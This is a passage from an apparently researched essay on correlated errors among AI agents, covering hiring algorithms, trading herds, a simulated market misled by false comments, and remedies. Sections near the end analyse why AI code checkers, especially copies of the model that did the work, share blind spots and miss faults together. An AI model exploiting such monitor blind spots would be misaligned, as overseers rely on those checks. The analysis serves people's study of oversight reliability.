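The range in which this happens can be narrow. In the example above, both firms adopt the algorithm to their loss only if it ranks the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, one firm would keep its assessor, and above it, both gain from sharing the algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples also show modest losses. With three candidates and one common kind of error, the firms' hires are worth about 4% less in total. With three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire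 falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Other choices of candidate values can produce much larger losses, but in one standard model of ranking, sharing makes no difference.

### Two agents that read the same documents

Firms can lose the benefit of separate judgements even when their agents are equally accurate. Ballestero and colleagues give an example in which half of all applicants are able and two firms each have jobs for a quarter of the applicants. Each firm's agent reads either CVs or cover letters. Either way, able applicants score 1 and less able ones score 0, plus a random error drawn from a standard normal distribution. Agents that read the same documents get the same scores. Each firm makes offers to everyone who scores above a pass mark, and applicants with two offers take the one they prefer.

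If both agents read CVs, the pass mark has to be 0.5 to let half of the applicants through. An able applicant has a 69% chance of passing and a less able one has a 31% chance. The two groups are equally large, so 69% of the people hired are able.

If one agent reads CVs and the other reads letters, every applicant has two separate chances. The firms can therefore set a higher pass mark, about 1.05, and still fill their jobs. An able applicant now has a 52% chance of failing at each firm and a 27% chance ($0.52^2$) of failing at both. For a less able applicant, the chances are 85% and 73%. So 73% of the people hired are able, although neither agent has become better at judging applicants.

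Both firms would therefore like their agents to read different documents. But if the agents are copies with identical prompts and no contact, the best they can do is choose at random, in which case on average 71% of the people hired are able. If both copies favour CVs, the average is 69%.

### The same people rejected everywhere

Rishi Bommasani and others argued in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) that monoculture could also lead many employers to reject the same people. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 4.2 million real applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company whose software scores applicants on how they play online games. For each job, pymetrics trained a classifier on the game results of at least 50 current employees. The classifiers were not language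 models, so the study is evidence about monoculture in general.

The software did not recommend 42% of applications, which very likely meant rejection. Of the people who applied for four jobs, about 3,600 (10%) got no recommendation. If every job had rejected 42% of its applicants independently, the figure would have been about 3%. Of the 522 people who applied for exactly ten jobs, only about 20 people (4%) got no recommendation. Some jobs were stricter than others, so Bommasani and colleagues calculated a baseline from each job's own rejection rate. The share of people rejected everywhere still exceeded this baseline for every number of applications.

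They then ran the classifiers on 939 people as if each had applied much more widely. The least successful person still passed 52 of the 495 classifiers. But when people applied only for jobs similar to those they had actually chosen, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

These results don't establish that the shared vendor caused the repeated rejections. Real applicants differ in ability, so even employers who share no software will often reject the same weak candidates, and Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of ability. They compared their data with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Repeated rejection in that experiment was about as common as independent decisions would produce, but the researchers had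 designed the applications to be equally appealing, so the companies had few real differences in quality to agree about.

The study also cannot separate the effects of shared models from those of shared information. An applicant's game results counted for every application in the next 330 days, so one poor performance could affect them all, even at employers with different classifiers.

Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, also question whether monoculture leaves more people without a job. If employers have a fixed number of jobs to fill, monoculture changes who misses out but not how many people do. When many employers judge independently, an able applicant is likely to impress at least one, so almost all the jobs go to the best applicants, provided extreme errors are rare enough. When employers share an algorithm, one bad score shuts an able applicant out of every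 job, and someone less able is hired instead.

In Peng and Garg's model, applicants do better on average under the shared algorithm, because anyone who receives one offer receives them all and can take their favourite. In Ballestero and colleagues' example, everyone who finds a job gets their preferred firm when the agents read the same documents, compared with about 63% when they read different ones. Peng and Garg also found that a shared algorithm reduces the advantage of people who can send many applications, since the same algorithm judges each one.

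These results depend on a fixed number of jobs and on employers all wanting the same people. Pymetrics set a pass mark instead of filling a quota, so more people could fail its screening everywhere. The harm may also depend on who bears it, because a higher average does little for someone whom every employer rejects for the same mistaken reason.

### Share trading when ChatGPT was down

The best field evidence from finance comes from moments when many investors lost access to the same model. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) studied 21 unexpected ChatGPT outages during American trading hours in 2023 and 2024. It compared 2,340 stocks during each outage with the same stocks at the same times on the previous five trading days.

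Private investors made 6.3% fewer trades during ChatGPT outages, so some of them were evidently using it to trade. Share prices also moved together less. The strongest common pattern explained 11.4% of the variation in five-minute returns across the market during outages, against 17.0% at other times. Volatility from market-wide movements fell by 27.5%, while volatility specific to single firms fell by 12.1%. He concludes that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs more alike and turns errors that would have cancelled out into a risk for the whole market.

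This is what one would expect if a shared model synchronised investors, but the evidence is indirect. The study had no records of what investors asked ChatGPT or who traded on the answers. It also found no significant change in how one-sided private investors' orders were, although herding should make them more one-sided. Orders did become less steady during outages.

Investors might also trade in the same direction because they are all better informed. To test this, He looked at how prices moved after the trades. After heavy selling with ChatGPT available, prices tended to fall for some minutes and then recover over several days, which suggests overreaction. After heavy buying, they tended to rise with no later reversal, which looks more like good information. The evidence that trading together does harm therefore comes only from the selling.

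Ballestero and colleagues cite another natural experiment, Cao, Wang and Yang's *When AI Fails* (2026), as field evidence that access to generative AI produced monoculture in cryptocurrency trading. Both studies examine how AI affected traders in an existing market, and neither recorded a crash caused by AI.

### A simulated market with a false story

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* tested more extreme conditions in simulation. In the first experiment, seven models traded in 64 invented situations. The researchers removed the part of each model's orders that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value. The rest of the orders still varied together. Averaging over any number of models could remove only about half of the remaining variance, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. At that correlation, the average of even a very large group varies about as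 much as the average of two independent agents.

The correlation was higher for pairs of more capable models, while having the same developer made no significant difference. This suggests that buying models from several companies would reduce the correlation less than one might hope. But the leftover behaviour included reactions to price trends and analysts' opinions that may have been sensible rather than mistaken. The statistical test also treated 21 pairs drawn from seven models as independent observations, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

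The second experiment was a market with one share, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Copies of one model traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The more AI traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. When all the traders were AI, the average gap between the price and the true value was 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model.

The researchers then gave every agent eight comments in each round, all claiming that the value shown was 25% to 30% too high. With only AI traders, the average gap rose to between five and seven times what it was with only random traders. Every order had pushed the price towards the true value when the comments were neutral, but with the false comments, only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders did, compared with 54% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 68% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's.

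The simulation shows that the same agents can steady a market when their information is good and disrupt it when it is bad. It gives weaker support to the title's claim about better models, because the market runs used three models and did not test whether more capable traders generally did more damage. The comments also told agents to trade on the lower value, and no run gave different agents different comments, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the agents' similarity and how much from false instructions that might also have misled a more diverse group of traders.

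### What regulators say about herding

Regulators have warned about this risk for several years. Ballestero and colleagues quote Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, who said in 2023 that AI could promote herding among traders "getting the same signal from a base model or data aggregator". His warning covers both shared training and shared information. The European Securities and Markets Authority, the Bank for International Settlements, the Financial Stability Board, the International Monetary Fund and the Bank of England have raised similar concerns, most recently in 2025. In December 2025, scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board published a report on AI and systemic risk.

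These are mostly warnings about what could happen, and according to He, evidence for them remains scarce. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) predicts that models trained on similar data will increase volatility in a crisis by making institutions act alike. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) applies the idea to software that trades electricity for households. A signal prompts some agents to buy, which raises the price, and the higher price becomes a signal to the rest.

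Competition authorities worry about agents whose decisions match too closely, as those of Anthropic's price-setting agents did. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said in 2026 that companies should ask whether an AI tool "facilitates coordination with competitors".

### Five checkers with one blind spot

Companies can also use several agents to check the same work, such as a piece of code or a planned transaction. Suppose that five checkers each miss 10% of faults and that the company stops the work if any of them objects. If they miss faults independently, all five miss one with probability

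$$0.1^5 = 0.00001$$

or 1 in 100,000. Now suppose that half of each checker's misses come from one shared blind spot. Five per cent of faults are then invisible to all five. Each checker still misses 10% overall, so it independently misses about 5.3% of the remaining faults. The chance that all five miss a fault is

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^5 \approx 0.05$$

or 1 in 20, which is 5,000 times the independent figure.

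| Number of checkers | Chance that all miss, independent | Chance that all miss, half of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% |

The second checker nearly halves the risk, and the other three barely reduce it further. Even if only 1% of each checker's misses came from the shared blind spot, all five would miss about 1 fault in 1,000, a hundred times as many as independent checkers would.

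The figure of one half is an assumption. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that different models often give the same wrong answer, which makes some overlap likely, but that finding concerns exam questions that both models got wrong. To estimate the risk for real checks, a company would need to know how often a second checker misses a fault that the first one missed. In this example that rate is 53%, compared with 10% for independent checkers.

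The overlap may be worse when the checkers are copies of the model that did the work. If an agent wrote unsafe code because its model can't recognize a particular weakness, the copies reviewing the code won't recognize it either. The 10% figure could then be accurate for faults planted by testers but much too low for faults the model introduces itself. Goel and colleagues found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve, which suggests that checkers from other companies would miss some of the same faults.

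### Where similarity helps or fails to appear

Similarity helps when agents need to match each other. Similar agents also kept the simulated market's price close to the true value as long as their information was accurate.

A shared model can also be accurate enough to make up for the lost diversity. In the hiring example, when two firms read different documents, 73% of the people they hire are able. The firms would do equally well with a single shared source whose errors were 18% smaller (a standard deviation of 0.82 instead of 1). One generation of models could quite plausibly improve on the last by that much. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem allows for this, because in their model sharing a sufficiently accurate algorithm always gives the better result. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the most that a related kind of hiring market could lose from monoculture,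 and concluded that it does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

The same argument is much weaker for safety checks, because hiring benefits from a good average, while a safety check has to catch the rare fault that the first checker missed. If a better model cut each checker's miss rate from 10% to 2%, but all the copies missed the same faults, five copies together would miss 1 fault in 50. Five independent checkers with the original 10% miss rate would miss 1 in 100,000.

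In some settings, agents' behaviour may not become more uniform. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for agents that then bargained for them as buyers and sellers. The outcomes varied at least as much as when people bargained directly. Who wrote an agent's instructions mattered as much as, and often more than, the information or code that agents shared. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) takes this to mean that differences between people affect their agents' behaviour through the prompts they write.

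This is good evidence against assuming that one model always produces one outcome. The apparent conflict with Romasanta and colleagues' finding that strategic advice changed little from company to company may come from the prompts. Romasanta and colleagues varied the facts about the company, while Imas and colleagues' participants told their agents how to act. Buyers and sellers also have opposite aims, which leads even identical models to act differently. Varied prices don't rule out shared mistakes, since a hundred agents could each negotiate a different price and all overlook the same clause in the contract.

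### Why this is harder to see than groupthink

Groupthink leaves evidence. Historians could compare Schlesinger's memorandum on the Bay of Pigs with what he said in meetings and see that discussion had hidden a disagreement. Isolated agents have no discussion to examine, only separate records. Each record may contain a sensible argument for a sensible choice, but it doesn't show that agents at fifty other companies made the same choice for the same reason.

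Agreement among isolated agents also looks like independent confirmation. Suppose that 10% of code changes contain a fault and that checkers never object to sound code. If one checker approves a change, the chance that it is faulty is about 1 in 91. If five independent checkers approve it, the chance is about 1 in 900,000, but this rises to 1 in 181 if half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot they all share. A manager who wrongly assumes that the five approvals are independent will therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of about 5,000. If the checkers had met first, the manager might at least wonder whether they had influenced one another.

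Testing the agents one at a time doesn't reveal the overlap either. *From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes this point for finance, where each agent may look acceptable alone while the group carries more risk than the institution can bear. The data needed to detect the overlap may also be split between organisations. An employer knows whom it rejected but not whether every other employer rejected the same person. Bommasani and colleagues could check this only because one vendor held the records for all 156 employers.

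Even a test of the whole group in ordinary conditions can mislead. *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026) describes a model by Qiu and Han in which AI traders represent the state of the market in similar ways. Their forecasts look varied while the market is calm but become more alike under stress. This result is theoretical, but if it holds in practice, a test in a calm market would overstate how independent the agents will be under stress, when their independence matters most.

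## Which remedies restore diversity, and against which cause

A company whose agents make the same mistakes can stop them from reading one another's answers, build them on different models, or give them different information. Each remedy acts mainly on one cause of agreement, so a company that picks one that doesn't address its problem may pay for it and gain little.

### Against influence: protecting the views agents already have

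Most of Janis's recommendations are for groups whose members have doubts but suppress them in meetings. As *Groupthink Theory* summarises them, the leader should encourage criticism and not state a preference at the outset. Several groups should work on the question in parallel, and groups should split into subgroups to assess proposals. Members should consult trusted associates privately, outside experts should sometimes challenge the group, and at least one member should play devil's advocate. Sacramento State's *Solving Groupthink* also lists second-chance meetings, where members can raise remaining doubts about a decision.

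Only the associates and the outside experts bring in knowledge that the members lack, and an outside expert is no help if it is another copy of the same model. The other measures recover what members already think, so they do little for copies that started out alike.

The nominal group technique builds independent work into a meeting. Members write down ideas in silence, read them out in turn, discuss them to clear up misunderstandings, and then rank them privately. The silent writing avoids the wait to speak that made brainstorming groups lose so many ideas, and the private ranking removes some of the pressure to conform that Asch's subjects felt.

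Software can do the same for agents by collecting every answer before it shows any of them. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested what this protects, mainly with up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model. The copies first answered alone, then revised their answers twice. During revision, some read the other copies' answers, some reread only their own, and some read answers to unrelated questions.

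On hard arithmetic problems, 30 copies that read one another's answers ended up with about as much variety as 1.8 independent copies, while the other two groups kept about as much as six. On hard exam questions, the copies agreed almost completely before reading any answers, so keeping them apart preserved almost no variety.

Reading each other's answers did not make the teams more accurate either. On the arithmetic problems, accuracy started at about 10% and rose by 18 percentage points when copies reread their own work and by 16 when they debated, so most of the benefit of debate came from having another try. Isolation preserved variety, but this was of limited use because the copies still tended to fail on the same problems.

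A company can also let agents communicate less. Suppose an agent that disagrees with the majority adopts the majority's answer with probability $a$ each time it reads it. If it reads $k$ colleagues in each of $t$ rounds, the share of disagreement that survives is roughly

$$(1-a)^{kt}$$

With $a = 0.1$, two readings leave 81% of the disagreement and twelve leave 28%. Only the total number of readings, $kt$, matters, so reading one colleague for four rounds has about the same effect as reading four colleagues once. The experiments fitted this fairly well. In teams of ten on the arithmetic problems, agreement (on the paper's rescaled measure) was 0.48 to 0.54 after two readings and 0.66 to 0.69 after twelve. A sparse network therefore protects diversity only if there are also few rounds.

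Agents may lose less diversity when they share work than when they share verdicts. In *AgentFugue* (2026), copies of one agent exchanged partial results through a common hub during long searches. Each copy needed fewer searches as the team grew from one to eight, and the copies' results still varied widely, which suggests that they were not all following the same route. But the software picked the right answer less often than at least one copy found it, so some of the benefit of this variety was lost.

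### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Experiments on people suggest that an assigned devil's advocate is a weak substitute for someone who really disagrees. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes one experiment in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a case. They believed they were exchanging arguments with other people, but the researchers had written the arguments in advance. In some groups everyone favoured low compensation. In others, one person argued for a high award, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments were the same in both cases, so any difference in their effect had to come from what participants believed about the dissenter.

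An earlier comparison of devil's advocates with sincere dissenters found that the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) then measured the quantity and quality of the solutions that groups produced. It compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to agree with the assigned position, and one known to disagree with it. The sincere dissenter did better than all three, including the devil's advocate who believed the assigned position. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth attributes this to the fact that you can't argue with someone who is pretending.

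Assigned dissent can help even when nobody disagrees. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates a plan against a counterplan built on opposite assumptions. Across 25 groups, those with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans.

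An AI model can also play devil's advocate in a human group. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) put 96 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" with opposing preferences. When the AI raised its own counterarguments, juniors were more satisfied with the outcome, by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. When it also passed on juniors' private objections as if they were its own, juniors felt 1.4 points less safe speaking up, partly because seniors ignored the AI. Overall, about 80% of decisions matched the seniors' preference.

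A copy of an AI agent that is told to object is a devil's advocate. The nearest thing to a sincere dissenter is an agent that reached a different answer on its own, perhaps because it uses a different model or saw different evidence. Nobody seems to have tested whether agents respond differently to the two, though researchers could do so by labeling the same objection in both ways. Soffer and colleagues found that one correct ally barely reduced conformity in most models, so a company should not rely on a dissenting agent to persuade the others, and can instead record and count each agent's first answer.

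### Against shared training: more variety from one model

Zhang and colleagues, who traced repetitive answers to raters' preference for typical text, propose a prompting method called Verbalized Sampling. The user asks for, say, five jokes and the probability of each, because asking for a single joke tends to produce the most typical one. They argue that asking for a distribution produces something closer to the range of jokes the model learned in pretraining.

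They compared this with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for a plain list. The scores run from 0 to 100, and higher means more varied.

| | One answer | A list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

The list alone accounts for 59% to 89% of the improvement. Human raters also found the version with probabilities the most varied, but for jokes it scored only slightly higher than the plain list (3.01 against 2.93 on a four-point scale).

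*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found even less benefit from the probabilities. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers when asked for all of them, and 78% with Zhang and colleagues' original prompt. For Llama 8B, the figures were 92% and 89%. So asking for probabilities may not help, although asking for many answers clearly does.

Asking separate agents for a list of answers makes them differ only if they choose different items. Two copies of a model will probably write similar lists, and if both take the first item, they still agree. Software can instead pick an item at random for each copy, which is fine for jokes, where every item may be good. In a code review, a list may reveal a fault that the model thought unlikely, but not one that the model can't recognise.

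Developers can also train for variety. The MoDA method in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses explicit markers to select different ways of answering, and is scored on quality and diversity together. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model to vary its answers on demand, and reports that this keeps the model from collapsing onto one kind of solution during later training on maths and code. A company could give each agent a different marker, but if every company left the setting at its default, their agents could still all make similar choices.

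### Several models, or many samples from the best one?

Using different models should help more, because one model's answer may include information that another's lacks. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) popularised a design in which several models propose answers and another combines them. It found that using different models consistently gave better results.

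*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of models and personas. The experiments used three small models on seven tests, with teams of two to sixteen agents voting on the answer.

| Team | Best accuracy at any size | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones |
|---|---|---|
| Identical agents | 65.5% | 16 |
| Different personas | 66.0% | 8 |
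| Different models | 71.5% | 4 |
| Different models and personas | 76.9% | 2 |

Personas alone raised accuracy by half a point, although they made the agents sound more different. On one set of science questions, personas raised diversity from 1.20 to 1.35 on a measure equivalent to the Vendi score, but accuracy by only 0.2 points. Mixing models raised diversity less, to 1.25, but accuracy by 2.5 points. A company that judged its team by how varied the answers looked would therefore choose personas, even though mixing models improved accuracy more.

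The main result, that two diverse agents match sixteen identical ones, is less impressive than it sounds. If the software breaks ties at random, a vote between two agents is right exactly as often as the agents are on average. Pooling therefore can't explain the result, so either the two agents were more accurate individually or the tie-break used other information.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They repeated the mixture design with six models, and the mixture won 59.1% of comparisons on an instruction-following test. Six samples from the best of those models, combined in the same way, won 65.7%. On tests of knowledge, code and maths, repeated samples from the best model for each test beat all 13 mixtures they tried.

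The two papers used different baselines. Yang and colleagues averaged their figure for identical agents over three models, including the weakest, while Li and colleagues compared mixtures against the strongest model. A mixture can beat that average and still lose to the strongest model.

A simple calculation shows when the mixture wins. Suppose a team averages two numerical estimates whose errors average zero. Let the best model's typical error be 1 and the other model's be $k$. Errors in two samples from the best model have correlation $\rho$, and errors in the two models' estimates have correlation $r$. Mixing gives a smaller average squared error if

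$$\frac{1+k^2+2rk}{4} < \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

Suppose the correlation between errors is $\rho = 0.8$ for two samples from the same model and $r = 0.4$ for samples from two different models (both values are invented). Averaging two samples from the best model then gives a mean squared error of 0.90, relative to 1 for a single sample from that model. Averaging one sample from each of two equally good models gives 0.70. If the second model's typical error is 50% larger, the mixture gives 1.11, which is worse than using the best model twice. The two options break even when the second model's typical error is about 26% larger.

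Li and colleagues' results fit this trade-off between quality and diversity. Across more than 70 teams per test, both improved performance, but a one-standard-deviation increase in quality improved it 1.4 to 3.2 times as much as the same increase in diversity. After 30 samples from one model, adding an equally good model raised accuracy by about two points, while adding one that was five points weaker lowered it by more than 1.5. Mixtures also scored slightly higher than a single model (60.0% against 59.7%) when questions came from all three subjects and the right specialist wasn't known in advance.

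Mixing models doesn't make agents fully independent. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates, teams drawn from three model families had a ceiling of 1.8 to 2.9 effective agents, depending on the test, compared with 1.2 to 1.8 for copies of one model. These results show only that mixing raises the ceiling, although the abstract says that mixed teams escape it.

### Against shared information: different signals and evidence

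When agents lose diversity because they share a signal, the remedy is to give them different signals. In the earlier example, 100 agents shared both a signal and a rule for reading it, so they counted as fewer than two independent agents. If a company divides them into ten groups of ten and gives each group an unrelated signal, only 9% of pairs share one. The average correlation falls from 0.64 to 0.06, and the 100 agents count as about 15 independent agents.

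When agents only need to make different choices, they can base them on a random signal that has no meaning. Private random numbers worked for GPT-6 Sol in the participation task, but not for the agents in the minority game, which barely used them. *Forty Shades of Blue* mentions a related prompting method, String Seed of Thought, which adds random strings to create variation. Each agent needs its own string, because a shared one could lead them all to the same choice.

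Giving agents updated information at different times can also help. Suppose 100 drivers choose between two equally good roads and always follow the traffic report. If 50 get a report that favours road A, and the other 50 get an updated report after the first group has filled A, the second group takes B. If the second report is only a delayed copy of the first, all 100 still take A. Sending a signal to only some agents works in a similar way, as the traffic warning did when a quarter of the drivers received it. But later agents also learn from an updated report what earlier ones chose. This is useful when choosing a road, but could start an information cascade when agents are judging facts.

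Different evidence can help a reviewer find a fault, unlike random numbers and staggered reports. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) studied teams in which GPT-5.6 Sol led workers that ran on the cheaper Luna model. With two workers assigned to planning, the team scored 3.2% higher than a single agent, and with sixteen it scored 7.1% higher. The paper attributes the gains to planners bringing back new information about the target program, while extra workers who wrote or checked code only divided up existing work. Sending more messages did not raise the score. Each of these teams ran only once, so the exact gains are uncertain.

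When evidence is split between agents, a reviewer with half the documents may miss a fault that is visible only in the whole set. The agents also have to share their facts, not just their verdicts, and most models did this badly in Anthropic's hidden-profile task.

### Finding the cause in a team of ten reviewers

Suppose a firm has ten copies of one model review its code, and a single objection stops a change. The numbers in this example are all invented. The firm collects 200 changes with known faults, including some that the model wrote itself, and runs four tests:

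1. The ten copies review the changes separately, with the same prompt and documents.
2. They read one another's reviews and give final verdicts.
3. The firm replaces some copies with models from other developers, and all ten review separately.
4. The firm returns to ten copies working separately, but gives some the design documents and others the test results.

Good reviewers agree on the faults they catch, so the firm looks at the faults they miss. If each reviewer misses a share $m$ of all faults, and a second reviewer misses a share $d$ of the faults that the first one missed, the correlation between their misses is

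$$r = \frac{d-m}{1-m}$$

Every reviewer in the example misses 20% of faults.

| Test | Second reviewer misses it too | Correlation | Effective reviewers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies, separate | 60% | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Copies, after discussion | 68% | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Mixed models, separate | 36% | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| Copies, different documents | 52% | 0.4 | 2.2 |

Discussion raised the correlation by 0.1, so banning messages between agents would help very little. Mixing models lowered it by 0.3, so the firm should try that first. If discussion had raised the correlation from 0.1 to 0.6, the firm should have collected reviews before letting the agents talk, and mixing models would have helped little.

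Each reviewer misses only 40 faults, so a small difference, such as 60% versus 68%, could be chance. The firm can save money by starting with small teams. Bertalanič and Fortuna used teams of two, three and five to predict the variety of answers in teams of up to 30, with average errors of 5% to 12%. The firm would need to check that this also works for missed faults.

Reid and colleagues suggest that a firm test for shared blind spots by giving every agent the same unfamiliar cases and seeing whether they all fail. To test for conformity, they suggest programming one agent to argue for a particular answer, then counting how often the others challenge it and how often they merely build on it.

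The firm also needs to check a new model's quality before buying it. The first model misses 20% of faults, and a second copy misses 60% of those, so the two copies together miss 12%. Suppose a new model misses 30% of faults overall but only 45% of those that the first model misses. The mixed pair then misses 9%. A weaker reviewer can therefore improve a check in which one objection is enough to stop a change, even where it would make an average of the reviewers' judgments less accurate. Mixing models also produces more false alarms. Ten reviewers that each object independently to 2% of sound changes would together stop 18% of them, whereas ten copies that all made the same false objections would stop only 2%.

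If the correlation stays high with mixed models and different documents, adding another language model is unlikely to help much. The firm would do better to add automated tests or a human reviewer.
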